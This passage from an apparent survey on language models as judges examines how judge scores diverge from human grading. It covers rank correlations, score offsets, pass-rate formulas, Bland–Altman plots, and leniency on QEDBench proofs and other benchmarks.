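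Five judges from three companies judged every battle twice, once with the answers in each order. Han and Kim counted a battle as a tie if the judge chose different systems the two times or called a tie either time. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength $s_i$ such that system *i* beats system *j* with probability $e^{s_i}/(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j})$, and ranked the systems by strength.

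Their first hypothesis, which restated the favourable view, was that the median kappa for single verdicts would be below 0.6 but the median tau for rankings would be above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67 (95 per cent interval 0.56 to 0.72), so the hypothesis failed.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, of 36 | Correct conclusions | Pairs without a stable correct result, of 23 |
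|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 | 16 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 | 3 |

A random ranking of nine systems has a tau of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.27, so chance could explain Luna's tau. Leaving Luna out raises the median tau to 0.78, only one pair of systems short of the threshold. The majority vote did worse than the two best judges.

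The kappas understate the judges' agreement with voters, because Han and Kim kept only battles in which the user had chosen a winner, so every tie that a judge called counted as a disagreement. The judges called ties in 12 to 22 per cent of battles. When Flash-Lite did choose a winner, it must have agreed with the voter about 70 per cent of the time, and Luna about 54 per cent.

#### Repeating a result with another judge

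A researcher without human votes may check a finding by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this method with the three cheapest judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. They used the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner, and counted a judge's conclusion only if it was also significant.

On average, 80 per cent of a single judge's conclusions matched the human ones, compared with 90 per cent when two judges agreed. This fits the second hypothesis, that replication helps, but the whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of 23 pairs and wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other changed nothing. When either had to agree with Luna, only eight of the 23 pairs still had a conclusion. Seven of those eight were right, which is a lower success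 rate than Haiku or Flash-Lite had alone.

When two judges agree, a researcher cannot tell which of these situations applies. Disagreement is more informative because it can reveal an unreliable judge.

#### Collecting more verdicts

Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce the human result. For each of the 23 pairs, they drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles and looked for the smallest size at which at least 95 per cent of samples gave that result. With Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 pairs. With human votes, eight pairs required 50 or more, so where these judges agreed with people, their verdicts were less noisy than single human votes.

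The other three judges did not reproduce the human result on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, respectively, at any sample size tested. On those pairs, the judge either favored the model that humans did not, or its win rate was too close to 50% to show a clear preference. A larger sample could settle only the close pairs.

#### Preferences for particular companies

Tau alone cannot show whether a judge's errors were systematic. Han and Kim simulated judges that made as many errors as the real ones, but at random, and each of the five real taus fell within its simulated range. Comparing the verdicts by company is more informative. Luna credited Anthropic's systems with 24.5 percentage points more wins than voters did, counting a tie as half a win. A shift of that size would turn a 70 to 30 loss into a win of about 54 to 46. Voters ranked the three Anthropic systems seventh, eighth and ninth, so lifting them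 above the other six would by itself reverse 18 pairs.

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also favoured Anthropic's systems, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Flash-Lite favoured Google's systems. However, Haiku, which Anthropic also makes, rated the company's systems lower than voters did, and Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's, so a judge's maker does not reliably predict its offsets.

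Haiku and Flash-Lite had offsets about as large as Opus's, yet they ranked the systems well. Both overrated Google's and OpenAI's systems, which held the top four places, and underrated Anthropic's, which held the bottom three, so the gaps between the two groups looked larger than they were. These offsets may reflect the exaggeration that Gera and colleagues describe rather than a preference for any company, as Han and Kim's measure doesn't separate the two. If they do reflect preferences, the same judges could rank much less accurately on a set of systems in which Anthropic's were the strongest.

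#### What a single vote can show

All three cheap judges disagreed with the voter in 15.8 per cent of the battles where none of them called a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened in only 3.5 per cent. The judges may share a bias, but the votes could also explain the gap, since good judges will all disagree with a user who picks the answer that most readers would reject. Han and Kim cannot separate the two explanations with one vote per battle. However, they point out that the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairs, where the noise in single votes averages out. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from voters.

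Users also vote for the answers they like, which may not be the correct ones. The two larger Claude models matched voters less well than Haiku did, and they may have given more weight to accuracy than to presentation. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing a very small, deliberately chosen share of the votes could change the order of the top systems in a human ranking.

Luna's poor result needs particular caution because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, and the gain from replication depends entirely on Luna. They also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. The failure of the first hypothesis is more reliable because it holds without Luna, but it is based on nine systems and one prompt. Results can also be worse on other tasks. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests ideas for marketing, reports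 rank correlations with human panels of typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often changed the models' order.

### The same condition in machine translation

Researchers on machine translation have measured these offsets directly. von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, studied XCOMET, an automatic metric that scores translations. They estimated $f_k(m)$, the average human score of system *k*'s translations when the metric gives them the score *m*, and $f_G(m)$, the same average for all systems together. Ranking systems by their metric averages assumes that all these functions are the same. The expected deviation measures how far that fails for one system:

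$$ED(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f_G(m_k^{(j)}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f_k(m_k^{(j)})$$

Here $m_k^{(j)}$ is the metric's score for system *k*'s translation of sentence *j*, and *N* is the number of sentences. A positive value, in units of the human scale, means the metric overrates the system.

For 15 systems translating Chinese into English, the functions differed widely. A metric score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst (the scores are penalties, so 0 is perfect). Humans gave the top two systems, Lan-BridgeMT and GPT-4, scores of −2.10 and −2.31, a gap of 0.21. XCOMET underrated both, but it underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.33 more, which was enough to overcome that gap and put GPT-4 first.

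A system can also drop in the ranking even when the metric scores it accurately. ONLINE-A had the smallest deviation of any system, −0.03, but fell from sixth to eighth because the metric overrated the two systems just below it.

Von Däniken and colleagues summarize the expected deviations by subtracting the lowest from the highest. The difference here is 2.8 points, which is large when the human averages span only 4.5. Yet XCOMET put 95 of the 105 pairs of systems in the human order, a tau of 0.81. The three systems it overrated most were also the three worst, so most of the overrating narrowed the gaps between systems without changing their order. The difference gives the worst case and does not predict how many pairs will change places.

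### Why a high rank correlation can flatter a judge

Kendall's tau counts every pair of models equally, including pairs that any judge would get right. Suppose the two models are far apart in 80 per cent of pairs, and the judge orders all of those correctly but guesses on the rest. It will get about 90 per cent of the pairs right, which gives a tau of about 0.8.

Adding weak models therefore makes a judge look better. The judge from the beginning of this section reverses B and C, which gives it a tau of 0.33 on three models. If we add two much weaker models and the judge ranks them correctly, it orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and tau rises to 0.80, even though it still reverses B and C.

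To remove this effect, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, calculated tau only for pairs of systems with similar automatic scores. BERTScore, a metric for summaries, had a tau of 0.77 over all pairs in SummEval but 0.42 over the closest fifth. For ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one, tau fell from 0.45 to 0.08 when they kept only pairs up to half a point apart, the typical improvement that researchers reported. On a second dataset, the same restriction lowered ROUGE's tau from 0.73 to 0.

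Benchmarks that use language models as judges have the same weakness. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) compared several such benchmarks with the Chatbot Arena ranking, first over all pairs of models and then over pairs whose benchmark scores differed by less than two points. Recent papers report improvements of roughly that size.

| Benchmark | Tau, all pairs | Tau, pairs less than 2 points apart |
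|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |

A tau of 0.20 means that the benchmark orders about 60 per cent of such pairs correctly. These benchmarks are weakest at comparing two versions of the same model, a comparison developers often make.

Some of the decline may come from the human rankings, since people also find it hard to separate similar systems. In SummEval, the closest fifth is only 24 pairs, and Deutsch and colleagues warn that there may be too few human judgments to order them reliably. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only pairs whose human ratings were clearly different, and still found a sharp decline. GPT-4o's tau on one set of prompts dropped by about 0.25 for systems within 40 Arena points of each other. A 40-point gap corresponds to a win rate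 of about 56 per cent.

When only a few models are compared, a judge can closely match the human ranking by chance. A random ranking of three models has a one in six chance of matching the human ranking exactly, and a random ranking of five has a one in 24 chance of reaching a tau of at least 0.8.

A single outlying model can also dominate Pearson's *r*, as Gemini Deep Think may do in the figures for ProofAutoGrader. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an invented example in which a metric has an *r* of 0.94 and a tau-b of 0.78 with human scores between 0 and about 8. Adding one point at 100 on both scales raises *r* to 0.99 but tau-b only to 0.82.

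### Ties and near-ties

Two models rarely have the same average, so at model level tau treats a lead of 0.01 points like a lead of 2 points. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes soft pairwise accuracy, which takes into account how strong the evidence for each lead is. Let $p_h$ be the statistical confidence, from 0 to 1, that the first of two models is better according to the human scores, and $p_j$ the same according to the metric. The pair scores $1 - |p_h - p_j|$. If $p_h$ is 0.55 and $p_j$ is 0.45, the pair scores 0.9, whereas ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it 0. Soft pairwise accuracy is more stable than ordinary pairwise accuracy when there are few models or few human scores.

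Grades for single proofs often tie, because many proofs deserve exactly 0 or exactly 7. Suppose six proofs have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One judge gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second judge gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets six pairs wrong by assigning different grades to the four proofs that humans scored 0. Their tau-b values are nearly identical, at 0.78 and 0.77. *Ties Matter*, by Deutsch and colleagues, recommends reporting the share of pairs that a judge orders correctly or correctly calls equal, which is 93 per cent for the first judge and 60 per cent for the second.

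Ties can also distort correlations within problems. If a judge gives every solution to a problem the same score, the correlation for that problem is undefined, and researchers usually leave it out of the average. A judge can then look better by giving all solutions to a hard problem the same score. In one translation contest, the metric MaTESe had the highest average tau-b within source sentences, but its average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296 and MaTESe 0.281.

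### When judges agree with each other

Some benchmarks have no human scores and report agreement among several judges instead. Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Magis-Bench*, had 23 models answer 74 questions from exams for Brazilian judgeships, and four language models graded the answers using the official marking schemes. To measure agreement, they used Kendall's *W*. For *m* judges and *n* models, let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that model *i* receives and $\bar{R}$ the average of these sums. Without ties,

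$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

*W* is 1 when all the judges give the same ranking, and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For Magis-Bench it was 0.984, which is equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of 0.98 between pairs of judges. No pair had a tau below 0.897.

This is strong evidence that the choice among these four judges hardly affects the overall ranking. However, the models' average scores ranged widely, from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, and the judges disagreed about some models that were close. GPT-5.1 as a judge ranked itself above Claude 4.5 Opus, while the other three judges ranked it below. The judges were split two to two on whether GPT-5.1 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

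The high *W* also does not reflect differences in leniency. Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 of the 23 models a higher score than any other judge did. *W* does not measure whether the shared ranking is right, either. If all four judges had offsets of 1.0 for B and 1.6 for C, they would agree perfectly on the wrong order.

Pires and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not show that the grades are correct. To check that the judges could recognise excellent work, they had a model write answers with access to the marking schemes, and these answers scored 9.96 on average. This shows that the judges follow the schemes when an answer matches them closely, but not that they would grade an ordinary, partly correct answer as an examiner would.

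Judges that agree on a ranking may still disagree about individual pieces of writing. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three judges scored writing by 32 models. The judges agreed closely on the ranking of the models, but their scores for individual samples mostly correlated at between 0.5 and 0.8.

Where human labels exist, judges often agree with each other more than with people. Han and Kim describe an analysis by the Chatbot Arena team in which 12 judges assessed 1,460 battles. Even when all 12 chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6 per cent of the time. A single vote is a noisy reference, but *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern with more careful labels. Three language models and two people classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. Kappa was 0.17 to 0.19 higher between the models than between the two people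 before they settled their disagreements. Yet the models' majority label had a kappa of only 0.57 with the final human labels, no better than the 0.60 of the best single model.

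## What a positive offset between judge and human scores means

An offset of +1 means that a judge scores one point higher than humans on average. Different grading patterns can produce the same offset, with different consequences. In the invented example below, three judges grade the same eight proofs from 0 to 7, and a proof needs 6 points to pass.

| Human score | Uniform shift | False passes | Compression |
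|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average: 3** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| **Passed: 2** | **2** | **4** | **1** |

The uniform judge adds a point to every proof. The false-pass judge agrees with the human on six proofs but passes two that the human failed, one of which is worthless. The compressing judge uses only scores from 2 to 6, which raises the scores of weak proofs more than it lowers those of strong ones. It passes fewer proofs than the human does, so a judge with a positive offset can still be stricter than the human at the pass mark.

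Subtracting a point from every score would correct all of the uniform judge's errors, but it would make the false-pass judge wrong about the six proofs it had graded correctly and still leave the worthless proof with 5 out of 7. Real judges mix these patterns and also score some proofs too low, so false passes raise the average only if they outweigh the false fails.

A uniform upward shift is impossible on most sets of proofs, because no score can exceed the maximum. (The example avoids this problem because it has no human score of 7.) If human graders give half the proofs full marks, a judge with an offset of +1 must add at least two points per proof, on average, to the other half. On QEDBench, a set of university-level proofs published by Gonzalez and colleagues, the average human score is 0.795 out of 1, so no judge could have an offset above +0.205. The most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick,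 has an offset of +0.106, more than half the maximum possible.

Comparing histograms of the judge's and the human scores may not reveal the pattern, because histograms don't show which judge score belongs with which human score. If the uniform judge swapped two of its grades, giving 7 to a worthless proof and 1 to one of the best, its histogram, average and number of passes would all stay the same.

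### Plotting the difference against the score level

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two instruments. *Cardiac Output Monitoring*, on measuring how much blood the heart pumps, recommends the standard method, the Bland–Altman plot. It shows each item as a point, with the average of the two scores on the horizontal axis and one score minus the other on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the mean difference, which for a judge is the offset, and two more mark the 95 per cent limits of agreement.

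The uniform judge's points all lie at +1. The false-pass judge has six points at 0, one at +2 and one at +6. The compressing judge's points fall from +2 and +3 for the worthless proofs to −1 and 0 for the best ones.

The mean difference is not meaningful when the differences change with the score level, according to *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine*. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI models, gives an example in which one method's readings average 27 units lower than another's. The differences scatter around zero at low readings but are clearly negative above 400, so the average of −27 describes neither range well.

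It is tempting to summarise the plot with a trend line, but this can mislead. With $x$ for the human score and $y$ for the judge's, the direction of the trend depends on

$$\operatorname{Cov}\left(y-x,\ \frac{x+y}{2}\right) = \frac{s_y^2 - s_x^2}{2}$$

The trend is flat whenever the two sets of scores have the same variance. In the example, the human scores and the false-pass judge's scores both have a variance of 5, so that judge's trend line is flat even though all its extra points went to failed proofs.

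*The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two measurement methods has negligible measurement errors* demonstrates the problem with simulated data. The less precise method's error was near zero at a true value of 25 and about −5 at 50. The Bland-Altman plot nevertheless showed a constant difference of −2.2, because random noise had restored the variation in that method's measurements that compression had removed.

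Plotting the difference against the human score alone avoids this, and gives the false-pass judge a slope of −0.4. But noise in the human scores then creates a downward slope by itself. If a grader gives a decent proof 0 by mistake, an accurate judge will appear lenient at the bottom of the scale. For a perfect judge, the slope is −(1 − *R*), where *R* is the reliability of the human scores. The two experts' scores on Trojan-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, and using that as *R* gives a slope of −0.11. A slight downward slope is therefore not evidence of leniency towards weak work. Plotting against the average of several graders' scores reduces this effect.

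### The pass-rate formula

With pass/fail grades, the offset is the difference between two pass rates. If humans pass a share *p* of the proofs, a judge with a false-pass rate of *F* and a false-fail rate of *M* passes a share *q*, which follows from the formula in the previous section (with *F* and *M* in place of *f* and *g*):

$$q = F + (1-F-M)p$$

Subtracting *p* gives the offset:

$$q - p = F - (F+M)p$$

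The offset is positive when the true pass rate *p* is below *F*/(*F* + *M*) and negative when it is above, where *F* is the share of bad answers the judge passes and *M* is the share of good answers it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this and gives the example of a judge that passes 30 per cent of bad answers and fails 10 per cent of good ones. That judge overstates any true pass rate below 75 per cent and understates any above it. The same judge can therefore look lenient on a weak model and harsh on a strong one, even though its error rates are the same for both.

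A judge can have a positive offset even when its false-pass rate, *F*, is lower than *M*, the rate at which it fails good proofs. If 20 per cent of the proofs are good, a judge with *F* = 10 per cent and *M* = 30 per cent passes 22 per cent of all the proofs. It is three times as likely to misgrade a good proof as a bad one, but there are four times as many bad proofs, so it wrongly passes more proofs than it wrongly fails.

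The slope, 1 − *F* − *M*, is the factor by which the judge shrinks differences between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies it as Youden's *J*, a standard measure of a medical test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad proofs equally often. Solving the formula for *p* lets us correct the judge's pass rate.

### Seven judges on QEDBench

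Five models attempted each of QEDBench's 272 problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Seven judges graded them, and a score of 0.9 or more out of 1 counted as a pass. Human graders passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the formula.

| Judge | Pass rate | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Agreement with humans | Slope | Offset turns negative above |
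|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 74.2% | 0.23 | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 85.7% | 63.6% | 3.8% | 77.0% | 0.33 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 45.7% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 0.49 | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3% | 43.0% | 5.2% | 82.7% | 0.52 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 75.4% | 41.4% | 8.7% | 80.9% | 0.50 | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.8% | 81.8% | 0.53 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 78.9% | 0.48 | 76% |

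Every judge passes more proofs than the humans did. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge that is strictest towards bad proofs, passes more than a third of them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a better guide to how offsets work than to how lenient the newest judges are.

Maverick passes three quarters of the proofs that humans failed. Its slope of 0.23 matters as much as its offset, because it shrinks a true gap of 20 percentage points between two models to 4.5, while random variation shrinks much less. If two models had true pass rates of 58 and 78 per cent on 272 problems, and their results were independent, the gap would be about five standard errors under human grading but fewer than two under Maverick's. The better model would still tend to come first, but the evidence that it is better would be much weaker.

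DeepSeek-V3 has the pass rate closest to the human one, which Gonzalez and colleagues describe as the closest alignment on strictness. The two rates are close partly because its mistakes cancel out. It wrongly passes 12.8 per cent of all proofs and wrongly fails 8.3 per cent, so it is wrong on about 21 per cent of them, though its pass rate is only 4.5 points too high. Four of the other six judges agree with humans more often.

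Over the full range of scores, GPT-5.2 Pro comes closest to humans. Its average score is 0.830, an offset of +0.035, and its item-level correlation of 0.69 is the highest of the seven judges, though it leaves about half the variance in human scores unexplained. Maverick has the lowest correlation, 0.50. Its mean absolute error is 0.17 and its offset is +0.106, so about four fifths of its total error comes from scoring items higher than humans did.

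### When error rates differ between models

Applying one pair of error rates to several models requires assuming that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on each model's work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this assumption judge invariance. It fails if some models' mistakes are harder to spot than others'.

Under this assumption, DeepSeek-V3 should be lenient towards weak models and harsh towards strong ones. The formula predicts that it passes 61 per cent of the proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the weakest of the five, where humans passed 45 per cent. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the strongest, it predicts 81 per cent against the humans' 86. The average scores do not show this pattern:

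| Model that wrote the proofs | Human pass rate | Human average | Maverick's average | DeepSeek-V3's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 86.4% | 0.906 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.836 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| o3-deep-research | 64.0% | 0.807 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.2% | 0.792 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 45.2% | 0.635 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

DeepSeek-V3 gives the weakest model almost the same average score as humans do, and the strongest model a slightly higher one. These averages don't support the prediction, though it could still hold for pass rates, which, unlike averages, exclude partial credit.

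The assumption must be wrong for Maverick. The formula predicts that Maverick passes 85 per cent of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs. Each pass scores at least 0.9, so the average score would be at least 0.77. The actual average is 0.71, so Maverick can have passed at most about 79 per cent. If Maverick's false-fail rate is the same for every model, its false-pass rate is at most about 65 per cent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and at least 80 per cent for the other four models combined.

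This may be because some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's failures were easy to recognise. For example, when asked about minimum spanning trees in a graph, it gave a proof about an unrelated problem.

Unequal offsets also change the ranking. Maverick raises the averages of o3-deep-research and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 0.16 but raises GPT-5 Pro's by only 0.10, so GPT-5 Pro drops from second place to fourth.

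### Offsets by field of mathematics

The QEDBench abstract reports inflation of "up to" +0.36 for Maverick, +0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max, +0.20 for DeepSeek-V3 and +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are the offsets in combinatorics, where each of these four judges was most lenient. Maverick's overall offset, +0.106, is less than a third of its maximum.

| Field | Human average | Maverick | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
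|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 0.57 | +0.36 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Graph theory | 0.62 | +0.16 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Discrete mathematics | 0.70 | +0.23 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Algorithms | 0.74 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Number theory | 0.80 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.85 | +0.13 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Analysis | 0.86 | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Probability | 0.89 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
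| Complex analysis | 0.90 | +0.03 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Differential equations | 0.96 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that in fields built on discrete structures, judges tend to give high scores to proofs that look rigorous but contain errors. The scale's maximum of 1 also accounts for part of the difference between fields. Human scores average 0.96 in differential equations, which limits the average offset there to 0.04, while in combinatorics it can reach 0.43. Maverick's averages are above 0.9 in both fields, even though the human averages differ by almost 0.4 points.

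Difficulty cannot fully explain the offsets. Humans passed 44 per cent of the proofs in combinatorics and 42 per cent in graph theory, yet Maverick's offset is more than twice as large in combinatorics as in graph theory. The judges also had plenty of room to be lenient in algorithms, yet six of the seven have an offset of zero or below there.

The most extreme values also come from the fields with the fewest problems. The published pass rates imply that combinatorics had 11 problems and complex analysis, where judges were harshest, had six. Gonzalez and colleagues think judges penalise unstated steps that human experts accept in routine complex analysis, but with six problems, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

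### When an offset matters

An offset does not change a ranking if it raises every model's average score by the same amount. Checking this requires calculating the offset separately for each model, because an overall figure can hide large differences between models.

Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, used Gemini 3 Pro to score three models from 0 to 5 on text, audio, video and image tasks. They say the judge typically scored 0.1 to 0.3 points below the average of three human annotators, but the mean offset across their 12 published averages is close to zero. On average, the judge scored Gemini 2.5 0.27 points higher than the humans did, and the other two models 0.15 points lower. It scored Gemini 2.5 higher on all four kinds of task.

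This is the opposite of compression, since Gemini 2.5 was also the model humans rated best. The judge ranked the models in the same order as humans did on every kind of task, but on images it reduced the gap between the other two models from 0.47 points to 0.08. The judge and Gemini 2.5 both come from Google, and it is impossible to tell from these averages whether the judge prefers the company's models or tends to exaggerate differences.

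Offsets also affect measured progress. Lee and colleagues warn that reported improvements may reflect a judge's errors instead of real gains. Under the formula, a judge with constant error rates makes a real improvement look smaller and can create a false one only by chance. With Maverick as the judge, an improvement from 50 to 70 per cent would appear as one from 86 to 91 per cent. A false gain that isn't due to chance requires a different judge, or a new model whose mistakes the same judge misses more often.

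Absolute claims are more vulnerable to a positive offset. Someone who relied on Maverick's scores would report that these five models can prove nine in ten of the problems, while the human graders found about two in three.

Mixing human and judge scores is riskier still, because the full offset then applies to only one of the models being compared. Human scores averaged 0.906 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 0.792 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a leaderboard combined the human score for Gemini with Maverick's score of 0.95 for Claude, Claude would appear to be ahead. This can easily happen when a benchmark starts with expert grading and later uses a judge to score new models.

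The effect of a positive offset on pass rates depends on how many pieces of work score just below the pass mark. The uniform judge in the first example passed the same two proofs as the human because no proof had a human score of 5. In a set with many 5s, the judge would pass all of them because it adds a point to each score.

### Whether the humans are too strict

An offset is a difference between two graders, so a judge that looks lenient may be accurate while the human graders are too harsh. Using the terms "false pass" and "true pass rate" means assuming that the human verdict is correct, an assumption that Lee and colleagues state explicitly.

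Human mistakes can make even a perfect judge look lenient. Suppose humans misjudge 5 per cent of proofs at random, the error rate estimated earlier for the Open Proof Corpus. With QEDBench's human pass rate of 67.7 per cent, a perfect judge would then seem to have a false-pass rate of 11 per cent and a false-fail rate of 2 per cent. The false-pass rate is higher because QEDBench has more good proofs than bad, so good proofs that humans wrongly failed would make up a noticeable share of all the failures.

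That is still far from GPT-5.2 Pro's 38 per cent. If all of GPT-5.2 Pro's false passes were human mistakes, the experts must have wrongly failed at least 15 per cent of the good proofs, or 26 per cent in Maverick's case. Error rates that high are hard to believe, given the double grading described in the first section.

Different standards more plausibly explain part of the gap. The judges' prompt allowed standard graduate-level theorems. The human experts had the same marking schemes but, according to Gonzalez and colleagues, routinely deducted 0.5 to 0.75 points when a proof relied on advanced theorems for its main steps or assumed that an object was finite.

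On one graph problem, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro each received 0.25 for assuming a finite graph, because the problem did not rule out infinite ones. Many textbooks treat graphs as finite unless they say otherwise, and a judge that followed this convention would count as lenient. On another problem, an expert gave all five models 0.5 because their definition of a plane dual did not depend on the graph being connected.

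In other cases, the judge was clearly wrong. Some submissions contained only the problem and an error message because the model had failed to produce a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of these 0.25 or 0.5, partly for "including the correct problem context and formatting". Such scores raise the offset without adding any false passes. Another problem, in algebra, asked for a proof of a false statement, and nearly every judge gave 0.9, a passing score, to supposed proofs that relied on invented properties.

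Human mistakes can also hide leniency. If a human and a judge both miss a flaw, the judge's false-pass rate comes out too low.

The grading procedure can also create an offset. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, had native speakers grade answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and compared their scores with those of five judges. Four judges were lenient, with mean signed errors from +2.01 to +6.56 per cent. The graders had written penalties only for errors they found in each answer, so a judge could raise the score by missing a penalty but could not lower it by penalising an error the grader had overlooked.

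The fifth judge, GPT-5.4, had a signed error of only −1.12 per cent, but its mean absolute error was still about 10 percentage points.

Abdoli and colleagues also found that their Egyptian and Iraqi graders differed in leniency, and they do not attribute the models' higher scores on the Egyptian questions entirely to better knowledge of Egyptian Arabic. A judge that applied one standard to both sets of questions would have a larger offset against the stricter group of graders, even if it graded every answer equally well.

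## Why judges give flawed proofs too many points

A flawed proof gets too many points when the judge overlooks the flaw, or notices it and deducts too little. Researchers have suggested several causes, including missing marking schemes and a bias toward polished writing. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the judge's input. There is much less evidence on how a model's training affects its grading.

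### Missed errors

A judge that finds no fault in a proof awards the points, so missing a real fault makes the score too high. The score is too low only if the judge reports a fault that isn't there or deducts too much for a real one. A judge that misses many real faults and reports few false ones will therefore be lenient, even if it deducts exactly the right number of points for each real fault it finds.

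Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured both kinds of mistake on a related task. Fourteen language models commented on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96 per cent of the valid comments but rejected under 25 per cent of the invalid ones.

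This weakness is hard to see in overall figures because only about 7.5 per cent of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96 per cent of valid comments and rejects 25 per cent of invalid ones agrees with the experts 91 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepts everything. The first judge's offset is only about 2 percentage points by the pass-rate formula in the previous section.

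Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It rejected 53.5 per cent of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8 per cent of the valid ones. Although it was better than the typical judge at telling the two apart, its pass rate on this set would be more than 11 points too low.

The judges often missed the same errors, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14. If each judge had independently caught 25 per cent of the invalid comments, only about 2 per cent would have been missed by all of them. Even with a catch rate of 15 per cent, the figure would be about 10 per cent.

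These comments were short and mostly valid, unlike many of the proofs that judges grade. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on longer material with more failures. It used 1,019 recorded attempts, some of them 100 steps long, by AI agents to complete tasks on computers and phones. Human annotators found that 57 per cent of the attempts had failed. Each judge read the agent's actions and reasoning, looked at the last five screenshots and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

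The judges wrongly accepted about three times as many attempts as they wrongly rejected. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The set has 1.3 times as many failures as successes, which explains little of the imbalance. In two thirds of all the errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task.

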